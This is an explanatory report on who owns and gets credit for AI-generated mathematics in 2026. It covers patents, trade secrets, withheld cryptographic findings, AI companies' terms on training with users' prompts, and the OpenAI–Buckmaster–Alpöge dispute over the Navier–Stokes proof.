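The gain has no commercial value. For a million samples, ignoring constant factors, the ordinary method takes about 20 million operations. The new exponent saves about three operations in every ten trillion, so a user would have to run about 170,000 transforms to save one operation. Constant factors make this worse. Vitalik describes most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms as "galactic", meaning their constants are too large for them to be worth using on any realistic input. An earlier human result saves far more in theory. Alman and Rao's *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity* reduced the leading constant from 5, in the 1965 algorithm, to 3.75, which cuts the number of operations on long signals by a quarter.

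A patent on the October algorithm would also have become outdated quickly. On November 24, seven weeks after the release, OpenAI published a proof that the number of operations can be reduced to roughly *n* times the square root of log *n*, and essentially no further. Maier calculates that even this could speed up a million-sample transform by a factor of at most four or five, ignoring constant factors, and notes that the theory leaves out the time spent moving data through memory, which dominates in real programs.

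The computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to emerge once mathematicians understood the ideas. If so, any patents would go to the people who worked out those uses, and OpenAI would have no special claim.

### Secrecy

A company that can't patent an algorithm can keep it secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's directive on trade secrets, both from 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Neither law requires a human author or inventor, or a minimum amount of work, so an algorithm that a model found from one prompt can qualify.

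Publication permanently ends trade secret protection. OpenAI gave up any trade secret in the October algorithms when it posted them, although it could still protect unpublished details of the model that found them. A proof of a famous theorem makes a poor trade secret because most of its value to a company is recognition, which requires publication. An algorithm with a practical use is more suitable because the company can run it on its own servers and sell only the results.

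Trade secret law prohibits theft and breach of confidence but allows independent discovery, a serious weakness when several companies have similar models. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, November 2026) discusses proofs from both OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. If either company had kept its proof secret, the other could still have published.

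### Cryptographic results that companies held back

The clearest cases of secrecy in late 2026 come from cryptography, where the companies gave security as the reason. On November 16, Anthropic shared results about lattices with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a body of outside specialists. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind a leading family of ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic also informed the US government before publishing on November 30. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released the same day, the new attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the current standards, so it poses no practical threat.

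Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), a machine-written summary of another outlet's report, relays an account from Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. He said Anthropic had planned to publish on November 25 but postponed twice, while rumors spread that it had broken much more important ciphers. Drake blamed accidental leaks from a review circle that was too large and used ordinary workplace chat. Anthropic had shared about 26 results and published four papers. Because one paper can contain several results, it may have held back fewer than 22.

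Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much less about a separate set of findings. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided against publishing their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

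Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, but they don't have only the companies' word for it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that American officials had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid.

The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that intelligence officials also worried that China might steal the work. The US government asked the companies to pause this line of research, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

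The restrictions on access could help the companies claim the methods as trade secrets, and an employee who leaked them might be liable. The secrecy's commercial value is less clear, given the companies' stated reasons for it. CIRG has asked AI companies to be more open about failures as well, by publishing which ciphers their models tried to break, which ones they couldn't, and how much effort went into each. Trade secret law can protect this information too, because knowing what doesn't work saves a competitor money.

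A discoverer who delays publication can lose priority. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found essentially the RSA cipher in 1973, four years before the MIT group. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. By then the cipher was named after the MIT researchers' initials, and MIT had held the patent for 14 years. Historians now credit Cocks with finding it first, but it is still called RSA.

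Anthropic and OpenAI risk something similar. If an academic publishes one of the withheld attacks first, mathematicians will normally give that academic priority. The joint statement helps such a rival a little by confirming that the attacks exist. It also does not establish which of the two companies was first.

A company can show that it had a result by a certain date without revealing the result. For the lattice papers, the outside reviewers can confirm what they received on November 16. For the later findings, each company could publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, and release the file once it was safe. Anyone could then check that the file matched the hash. This would prove that the company had the file when it published the hash, but not that the ideas in it came from the company's own people or models.

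## What AI companies' contracts say about outputs and unpublished ideas

Many mathematicians now type unpublished work into models owned by companies that publish proofs of their own. Copyright, patents and trade secrets protect few of the ideas in that work, so what the company may do with it depends mainly on the contract for the account.

### Terms for personal accounts

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on January 1, 2026, and cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, found the same text in October, as shown in its *OpenAI Terms of Use*. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for its Irish subsidiary took effect on October 8, 2025. Google spreads its rules over several documents. One of them, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, covers developers who connect their own software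 to Google's Gemini models. The copy used here is from April 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns an output? | The user, as far as OpenAI is concerned | The user, if they have complied with the terms | Google does not claim ownership |
| Can another user get a similar one? | Yes | Yes, since nothing in the assignment prevents it | Yes |
| Can the company train on prompts? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes on the free developer tier, no on the paid one |
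| Who may read them? | Authorized staff and contractors, for four purposes | Authorized staff, for example to enforce the usage rules | Human reviewers, for free developer use and some chatbot conversations |

ConductAtlas' *Intellectual Property Assignment of Outputs* describes Anthropic's default policy on training. According to Terms.Law, a legal commentary site, Google can keep chatbot conversations for up to three years if its reviewers have read them.

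OpenAI assigns to the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in an output, and Anthropic uses nearly the same words. An assignment can only transfer rights that already exist, and "if any" means that OpenAI doesn't promise there are any. US copyright doesn't cover a proof that a model wrote by itself, so the user has no copyright to enforce against a stranger who copies it. OpenAI does agree, however, not to claim the text for itself.

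The assignment could matter more in the UK, where the law on computer-generated works might make the company the first owner of the copyright. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK, would then pass the copyright to the user.

OpenAI also forbids users from presenting an output as human-made. A mathematician who claims an OpenAI model's proof as their own therefore breaks a contract as well as a professional custom, although only OpenAI could enforce the contract. Users may not train competing models on outputs, but OpenAI may train on users' conversations and then compete with those users to prove theorems.

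### What happens to an unpublished lemma

Suppose a mathematician types an unpublished lemma into ChatGPT, and OpenAI later publishes a proof that uses it. If the mathematician used a personal account with training allowed, OpenAI was free to train a model on the lemma. Its consumer terms contain no promise of confidentiality, so OpenAI has not breached its contract.

The mathematician still owns the copyright in their write-up and could object if OpenAI published the write-up's wording, but not if the proof used only the mathematics. A trade secret claim would probably fail too, because typing an idea into a service that may train on it does little to keep it secret, and few lemmas have commercial value.

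The mathematician's remaining claim is to credit. The saved chat shows that the mathematician had the lemma in March, which is better evidence than most people have of a private conversation. But a private chat does not establish priority, and OpenAI's staff might truthfully say they had never heard of the lemma. The mathematician could reasonably ask for an acknowledgment in a revised version, but has no legal way to get one.

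In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, but the promise does not cover earlier ones. A user can also easily lose this protection for a conversation by accident, because clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. OpenAI staff can still read chats for other purposes, such as investigating abuse.

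If OpenAI trained on the lemma despite the opt-out, the mathematician would have a claim for breach of contract, but it would be worth little. The US terms limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, which is $2,400 for someone paying $200 a month. The terms also exclude indirect losses, which would probably include a job that went to somebody else. Users who didn't opt out of arbitration in time must bring most claims individually before a private arbitrator, though they can ask a court to order a stop to the infringement or misappropriation of intellectual property.

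European consumers can sue in their local courts under local law, but the European terms still apply the liability limit and California law to business use. It is unclear whether a professor's research counts as business use.

A coding tool such as OpenAI's Codex may take in a whole folder of drafts rather than one lemma. The rules on training depend more on the type of account than on the tool. With a personal account, OpenAI may train on Codex tasks as it does on chats. Codex also has a separate setting for training on "full environments", which opting out in ChatGPT does not change, so a mathematician who has opted out there may still be allowing training through Codex.

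Business accounts are much safer for unpublished ideas. In the May 2025 version of its business contract, OpenAI agreed to treat customers' content as confidential and not to use it to improve its services without their explicit consent. According to ConductAtlas, a newer version took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, for schools, also forbid training on customer content. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* reports that Google does not use prompts from its paid developer tier to improve its products.

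If the lemma came from a business account, its owner could sue for breach of confidence, and would have a better trade secret claim because OpenAI had agreed to keep the material secret. But the May 2025 contract exempts anything OpenAI developed independently, so the outcome would depend on where the model got the lemma. Damages could include lost profits but could not exceed a year's fees unless OpenAI had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

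A university often owns the account, and the contract gives no rights to third parties. A mathematician using a university account would therefore have to persuade the university to bring the contract claim.

### How an idea could get from a prompt to a company's proof

The mathematician Andreas Thom has already raised this question with OpenAI. One of the ten results OpenAI published in August 2026 concerned non-sofic groups, which are infinite groups that finite permutations cannot approximate. OpenAI acknowledged that the result relied heavily on earlier work by Thom and Gábor Kun. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), summarizing an article in *The Verge*, reports that Thom and colleagues had talked to ChatGPT before the announcement. Thom was struck by how thoroughly OpenAI knew methods that were neither the most obvious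 nor the most promising route to the result.

Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether the conversations could have been in the training data, or available to the model while it worked. Thom says the reply covered only direct access to chats. The suspicion that the model drew on the conversations is reasonable but hard to assess from outside, because the model could also have learned any methods in the published papers.

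**Training on conversations.** OpenAI tries to remove personal information from conversations before training on them. The blog post *Your data never left your computer* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company uses this de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, as every company that makes language models does. Thom objects that this removes the name but leaves the idea. Deleting a chat may not remove the idea either, because OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days but exempts those it has already de-identified.

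The company can check whether an account's settings allowed training, and search its training data for distinctive phrases or notation. An unusual mistake that appears in both the user's draft and the company's proof would be strong evidence of copying. If the user typed the lemma after the model's training cut-off (the date of the newest material in its training data), the model did not learn it by training on that conversation.

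A long project may involve several cut-offs. OpenAI moved its agents to a further trained version of the model while they were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, so anyone checking needs the dates for both versions. The period a denial covers also matters. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports OpenAI's statement that Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model, but the mathematician, Buckmaster, had been putting drafts into Codex for longer than that.

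Another test is to give the same task to a model trained before the user typed the lemma. If it finds the same proof, the user's conversation was not necessary. If it fails, the result is harder to interpret because older models are usually weaker in other ways and any model can fail by chance. A model that finds a certain proof in one attempt out of ten on average would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. It would fail fifty times in a row only about 0.5% of the time, but fifty attempts may cost too much. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. The fairest test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the conversations and one without, but that would cost even more.

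**Staff access.** OpenAI allows authorized staff and contractors to read consumers' conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters, and improve its models if the user has not opted out. It logs all such access, so the log for an account should show whether anyone on the company's mathematics team opened the user's conversations. The log may be less useful once a conversation is in a de-identified dataset, where a reader could come across a user's lemma without knowing whose it was.

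OpenAI's Noam Brown has denied that anyone looked at the prompts in the Navier–Stokes case, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. An outside auditor could check such a denial against the logs.

**Stored memory.** ChatGPT can save details from a user's chats and use them in that user's later ones. A user's ideas are unlikely to reach a company's proof this way, because someone would have to run the model from the same account or connect it to users' stored data. A complete record of what the agents read during the run would show whether that had happened. According to TNW, it would help settle the Navier–Stokes dispute if OpenAI released its agent logs, and if it were known which products and plans the mathematicians used and whether their data was eligible for training.

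The company may learn of unpublished work by word of mouth, for example if a colleague mentions the lemma at a conference or a rumor spreads that somebody has solved the problem. Even a rumor with no mathematics in it helps the company decide where to spend its computing budget. Chat logs and training data would contain no record of this. The relevant evidence is the date and text of the first prompts, and what the staff wrote to one another before sending them. If the staff suggested an unusual method in a prompt and the user had not published it, the company should be able to explain who thought of it.

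Users can do little of this checking themselves because the company holds nearly all the evidence. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarizes a report in *Science* on what researchers can and cannot know about how an AI service handles the ideas they give it. A mathematician can at least keep dated drafts and a record of their account settings.

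### Employers and universities

The user's employer may also have a claim. Buckmaster, who works at New York University, described his collaboration with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic as "purely personal", without official involvement by either employer. According to TNW, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic because the pair had acknowledged using internal Anthropic models for one proof. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an employee can use an employer's equipment for a project done on their own initiative.

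An employer may own the text, the code or a patentable application. To decide whether an employer owns the copyright, American courts ask whether the work was the kind the employee was hired to do, whether the employee did it mostly during working hours and at the workplace, and whether they did it at least partly to serve the employer.

Who owns an employee's invention depends largely on the employment contract. California law stops employers from claiming an invention that an employee develops entirely on their own time and without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless the invention relates to the employer's business or research. That exception leaves little protection for a mathematician at an AI company that does research in mathematics, and using an unreleased company model would weaken the employee's case further. A confidentiality clause may also let an employer control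 when an employee can publish, even if the employer owns none of the work.

American universities commonly leave professors the copyright in their articles but claim patentable inventions, and sometimes software, made with substantial university resources. A Lean proof is both scholarship and software, so a policy written before such proofs were common may give a professor the paper and the university the code. Buckmaster paid for AI tools out of research funds. Whether that counts as using university resources would depend on the university's policy and the terms of the grants.

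Someone who works with both a university and a company can sign conflicting agreements. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), a researcher had agreed to assign future inventions to Stanford, then visited a company and signed a form that said "do hereby assign". The lower court held that the form took effect first, because Stanford's agreement was only a promise to assign later. The Supreme Court then ruled that federal funding did not automatically give Stanford the patent rights. A mathematician who visits an AI company should compare the wording of the two agreements before starting work.

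If a mathematician signs up for ChatGPT with a university address, OpenAI may move the account into the university's business account after giving notice. The administrator could then read the conversations. Users also guarantee that they have the rights needed to submit their prompts. They may not have those rights if they paste in a coauthor's draft or a manuscript they are refereeing.

### OpenAI's talk of sharing in discoveries

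OpenAI's current terms give it no share in what users discover, but its executives have discussed taking one. In January 2026, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in a blog post that licensing, agreements based on intellectual property, and pricing tied to results would "share in the value created". The Information reported that at Davos, Friar gave the example of taking a license to a drug that a customer had discovered with OpenAI's technology.

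Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of individual users' discoveries. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI researcher, denied this. He said Friar meant partnerships with large organizations that had expressed interest in such deals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

The company did not drop the idea for those organizations. On February 3, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that OpenAI might pay a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" in return, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). Altman added that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time. The next day, Albergotti (2026) predicted in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work* that the plan would fail. When OpenAI announced a partnership with the drug maker Novo Nordisk in April, neither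 company answered questions from The Daily Upside for its article *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*.

Mathematicians have less to fear from such a royalty plan than drug companies do, because theorems, unlike drugs, aren't sold. The exception is work that leads to a commercially useful algorithm. OpenAI could still change its terms for individuals, but it would have to give them at least 30 days' notice of a change that seriously disadvantaged them. Those who disagreed would have to stop using the service.

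## The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

The most public dispute over credit for an AI-generated proof began in September 2026, just after OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a closely related problem three weeks earlier, and had been putting their unpublished drafts into OpenAI's Codex.

### Blow-up with and without an outside force

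The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. The main one is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

The left side is the acceleration of a tiny parcel of fluid moving with velocity *u*. On the right, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity, or internal friction, and *f* is an outside force such as gravity or the push of a propeller. A second equation states that the fluid is incompressible. The question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't blow up, so the answer has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains.

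Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the prize problem. It lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves the problem. Statement A is that a fluid filling all of space, with no outside force, always stays smooth. Statement C is that some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. Statements B and D are the versions of A and C for a fluid whose motion repeats periodically in space. A and C could both be true, because A is only about fluids with no outside force. A proof of C therefore solves the problem as Fefferman wrote it but leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

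The force *f* has to be smooth, meaning that it and all its derivatives vary without jumps. Otherwise the task would be trivial, because anyone could choose a flow that blows up, put it into the equation, and define *f* as whatever is left over. A simpler equation shows why such a force may not be smooth. Suppose a quantity *x* obeys *x*′ = −*x* + *f*, so that friction slows it and *f* drives it. For *x* to equal 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1, *f* must be 1/(1 − *t*)² + 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite too. In the Navier–Stokes equations, the terms other than the force can all grow without limit and still cancel one another. The difficulty is finding a flow in which they cancel so closely that the leftover force stays smooth through the blow-up.

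Few people were looking for a proof that involved the external force, *f*. According to Scientific American, most experts leave *f* out of the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether a fluid blows up.

### The program of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Diego Córdoba of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences and Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University saw that the neglected force might help them approach the problem. Most of their colleagues were building on a 2013 result by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, who had used computer simulations to find a blow-up in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Hou and Luo simulated fluid in a cylinder, whose walls helped cause the blow-up. In his 2021 dissertation, supervised by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa developed methods that needed no computer. By 2023 he and Córdoba had proved that the Euler equations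 can blow up under a rough force.

Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains how the method builds a solution in stages. It starts with a gently varying flow and adds a small, rapidly oscillating correction shortly before the blow-up time. The existing flow amplifies the correction exponentially, so a tiny extra force is enough to start it. Once the correction dominates, it amplifies another correction that oscillates even faster. After infinitely many stages, the speed is infinite, but the total of the extra forces is finite.

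The total force is smooth only if the extra forces shrink fast enough as their frequency increases. Differentiating a wave multiplies its size by its frequency. Suppose the corrections have frequencies 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the extra force at frequency *λ* has size 1/*λ*². These forces have a finite sum, and so do their first derivatives, which have size 1/*λ*. But the second derivatives all have size 1, so they have no finite sum and the total force is not smooth. For a smooth force, the sizes must shrink faster than 1/*λ*ⁿ for every *n*. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not achieved that for the Euler or Navier–Stokes equations.

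### What Buckmaster and Alpöge proved in August

Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this program in 2025. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and ran Codex mostly with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year. Then, on August 15, 2026, they obtained blow-up under a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids that rise or sink as their density varies. Lean accepted the Euler proof a week later.

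A language model wrote the proof, which Buckmaster called the most horrendous he had ever read. Tao describes the work as heavily AI-assisted. It may well count as AI-generated, since a model produced the first complete argument, although people chose the approach, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had invented.

The pair believed they had a proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with weakened viscosity, but Lean had not finished checking it, and they had not solved the full problem. On September 7, before OpenAI announced anything, Tao wrote that he thought it highly likely that their variant of the method would extend to the full equations.

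### The rumor and the 88-hour run

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of events. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI later realized that the rumors were about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

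The model ran as thousands of agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages within their group. Staff gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. They also assigned some easier problems, including blow-up in the Euler equations without force. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to build on. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

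On Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof of C and D. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean. The agents working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages.

In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and becomes narrower relative to its height. If *τ* is the time left before the blow-up, the radius of the vortex's core shrinks like *τ*<sup>1/2</sup> and its height like *τ*<sup>1/2−*h*</sup>, where *h* is a fixed number below 1/100. The speed grows like *τ*<sup>−1/2−*h*</sup>. Whenever *τ* falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower and its fluid moves slightly more than ten times as fast. The core's energy still goes to zero, because its volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows.

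This vortex alone would need an infinite force in the ring where it meets the calmer fluid outside. The proof therefore adds bursts of small waves in the ring. A tiny external force starts each burst, the vortex amplifies the waves, and the momentum they carry replaces the infinite part of the force.

### The conversations of early September

On September 3, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was increasingly realistic and could spoil the problem as a source of further ideas. OpenAI's agents had been running for about two days by then.

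Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI the same day. A colleague had told Buckmaster of a rumor that Anthropic had solved a major problem, and Alpöge had received tips that news of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster's email explained that the collaboration was personal and that the pair would soon post their work, but it did not name the problem or the method. By Buckmaster's account, the mathematician replied that details would help them avoid competing, and offered computing power. The reply, as Buckmaster quotes it, did not mention the agents, which the mathematician may not have known about.

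OpenAI asked for a meeting on Friday, and Buckmaster put it off until the following week. On Sunday, September 6, with the proof finished, OpenAI asked again. Sébastien Bubeck, one of its researchers, also texted Alpöge that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input". According to TNW, Bubeck offered in the text to share everything, including the prompts, and promised that Alpöge and Buckmaster would get all the academic accolades. Alpöge asked exactly what the theorem was, and Bubeck said it was blow-up with a force.

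Buckmaster spoke to Bubeck and the other OpenAI mathematician twice that afternoon, without Alpöge. The talks broke down. Just before midnight on Monday, Buckmaster released the pair's three papers, which he considered unfinished, and a four-page statement about the affair. He apologized for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". OpenAI published its proof about 12 hours later.

Buckmaster, Bubeck and OpenAI agree that OpenAI started on the problem because of a rumor about the pair's work, and that its agents finished a proof the pair did not have. They also agree that OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations and offered them some form of credit for Navier–Stokes, which Buckmaster refused.

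### What OpenAI offered, and whether Alpöge had to be left out

In Buckmaster's account, OpenAI made two proposals. Under the first, the pair would post their Euler result, and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day and say that the pair deserved the Clay prize. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper once the Euler result was out, acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found the proof, which he had not seen. He writes that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" and complained that it was annoying that Alpöge worked at Anthropic.

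Bubeck replied on X on September 8 that he had contacted the pair with the best intentions and was surprised to learn on the call that they had solved Euler, not Navier–Stokes. The two sides then discussed options, including making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof. During that discussion, Bubeck remarked that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, because he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to give an Anthropic employee access to it. He denied ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work.

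The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Bubeck's denial is about the pair's own papers, but the paper Buckmaster says he was to write alone was about OpenAI's proof. Both men connect the objection to Alpöge with Alpöge's employer. In both accounts, the offer of authorship on Navier–Stokes depended on leaving Alpöge out, while the offer to let the pair publish first did not. Bubeck's text had promised the accolades to both Buckmaster and Alpöge, so the terms got worse for Alpöge within a day.

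Bubeck was in a difficult position because a company has reason not to show an unreleased model to a rival's employee. That is a reason to restrict access to the model, but it has little to do with who deserves credit. OpenAI could have shared the finished proof, which it published two days later.

They also disagree about how the call ended. Buckmaster says he told OpenAI that he would go public if it released the result in the way it had proposed, and was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" When he asked why speaking out would do that, he was told that OpenAI's side did not have to be nice. He presents the exchange as a threat. Bubeck says that he was facing "a litany of slander", including a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he asked why anyone would risk a career over them. He has apologized for what he called an "extremely poor choice of words" and says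 he retracted it on the spot. Buckmaster does not mention a retraction in his statement. Bubeck also complained that Alpöge had refused every invitation to join the calls, which made him feel that he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Bubeck within half an hour. He wrote that Bubeck and the rest of the team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout", and confirmed that OpenAI had offered to let the pair go first, suggest them for the prize, and make Buckmaster lead author. Altman had spent much of the weekend talking to the team, but Buckmaster does not list him among the people on the calls. Altman's support is good evidence of what OpenAI meant to offer, but weaker evidence of what Bubeck said.

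The amount of human input is easier to settle. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that it had only given the model the problem statement. During the call he learned that a whole team had worked on the effort, had tried easier problems first, and had used Codex to write the prompt OpenAI showed him. OpenAI confirms in its announcement that staff redirected agents, chose what to show them and passed ideas between groups. Bubeck adds that the team could not have contributed much mathematics because nobody on it had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. The staff probably managed the search without supplying the argument, but "very little human input" is still a misleading description of the run.

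### Whether the drafts could have reached the model

Buckmaster asked on the call whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions. He was told that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He adds in his statement that he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and is not accusing anyone.

Some reports claimed more than he did. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* says he heard on September 3 that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method. His statement mentions only tips that information about their progress had reached the company. He began to suspect that OpenAI had used their method when he heard, three days later, that its result involved a force.

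In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It said that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, OpenAI said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have had any influence, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. This second denial covered only those prompts.

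Those two months began in early July, so they include the breakthrough of August 15. If the denial is true, the model did not learn the decisive step from Buckmaster's prompts. In the earlier drafts, the pair worked through the literature and improved preliminary results. A model could have learned from those drafts, at most, some partial results and the fact that two capable people thought the approach worth pursuing. OpenAI has not explained publicly how it went from being unable to rule out an influence to calling one impossible. It may have checked the account's records in between.

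As TNW noted in September, no independent process had tested either side's account. No public inquiry appears to have done so since.

### How each side credited other people

In his statement, Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and says that neither he, Alpöge nor a language model invented the program. He thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

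OpenAI's manuscript lists "OpenAI" as its only author. The first version was 165 pages long and cited 16 works, none by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. Readers complained about the omission, and one reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had added references. The first version did cite a 2019 paper by Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol, which shows that weak solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which need not be smooth, are not always unique. OpenAI's separate manuscript on the Euler equations does cite a paper by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and a third author, and describes their construction.

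The missing citations were a failure of credit whether or not the agents used the program. Anyone publishing on blow-up with a force would normally credit whoever opened up the subject, and a referee would have asked for this. But the omission is weak evidence of where the agents got their ideas, because a model can use what it learned from a paper without citing it, or cite a paper it didn't need.

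Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Scientific American credits the two mathematicians with the approach the AI used. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock". Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it would have been nice to do it themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

### The proof without a force

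On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This refutes statement A, and it also proves C again because zero is a smooth force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the strategy as one of the strategies that experts had expected to work. A computer builds an approximate solution that looks the same each time one zooms in by a fixed factor, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. This approach is closer to the computer-assisted tradition of Hou and Luo than to the forcing program.

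The 79-page paper came with a Lean version. The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the authors had yet to release a key numerical calculation. Tao found the general strategy clear but thought the paper needed more work to be a properly written proof. On the same day, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a more polished paper on the Euler equations without a force. OpenAI had already announced that result in September.

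Going by public release, priority for the four results is evenly split.

| | With a smooth outside force | Without an outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | Buckmaster and Alpöge, September 7 | OpenAI, September 8 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI, September 8 | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November 20 |

The November proof does not help settle the September dispute. It shows that Buckmaster and Alpöge could finish a Navier–Stokes proof, but they did so 11 weeks later, with a different strategy, and after OpenAI had published its own.

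### How independent OpenAI's proof was

Two days after the announcement, a mathematician signing as "a worried Belgian researcher" published *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). The author, who knows Buckmaster slightly, was disturbed by his account but warned against speaking of plagiarism without more evidence. The essay distinguishes three cases: using confidential drafts would be a serious breach, learning indirectly that a strategy is promising would be unfair given OpenAI's resources, and finding a similar method independently would be legitimate.

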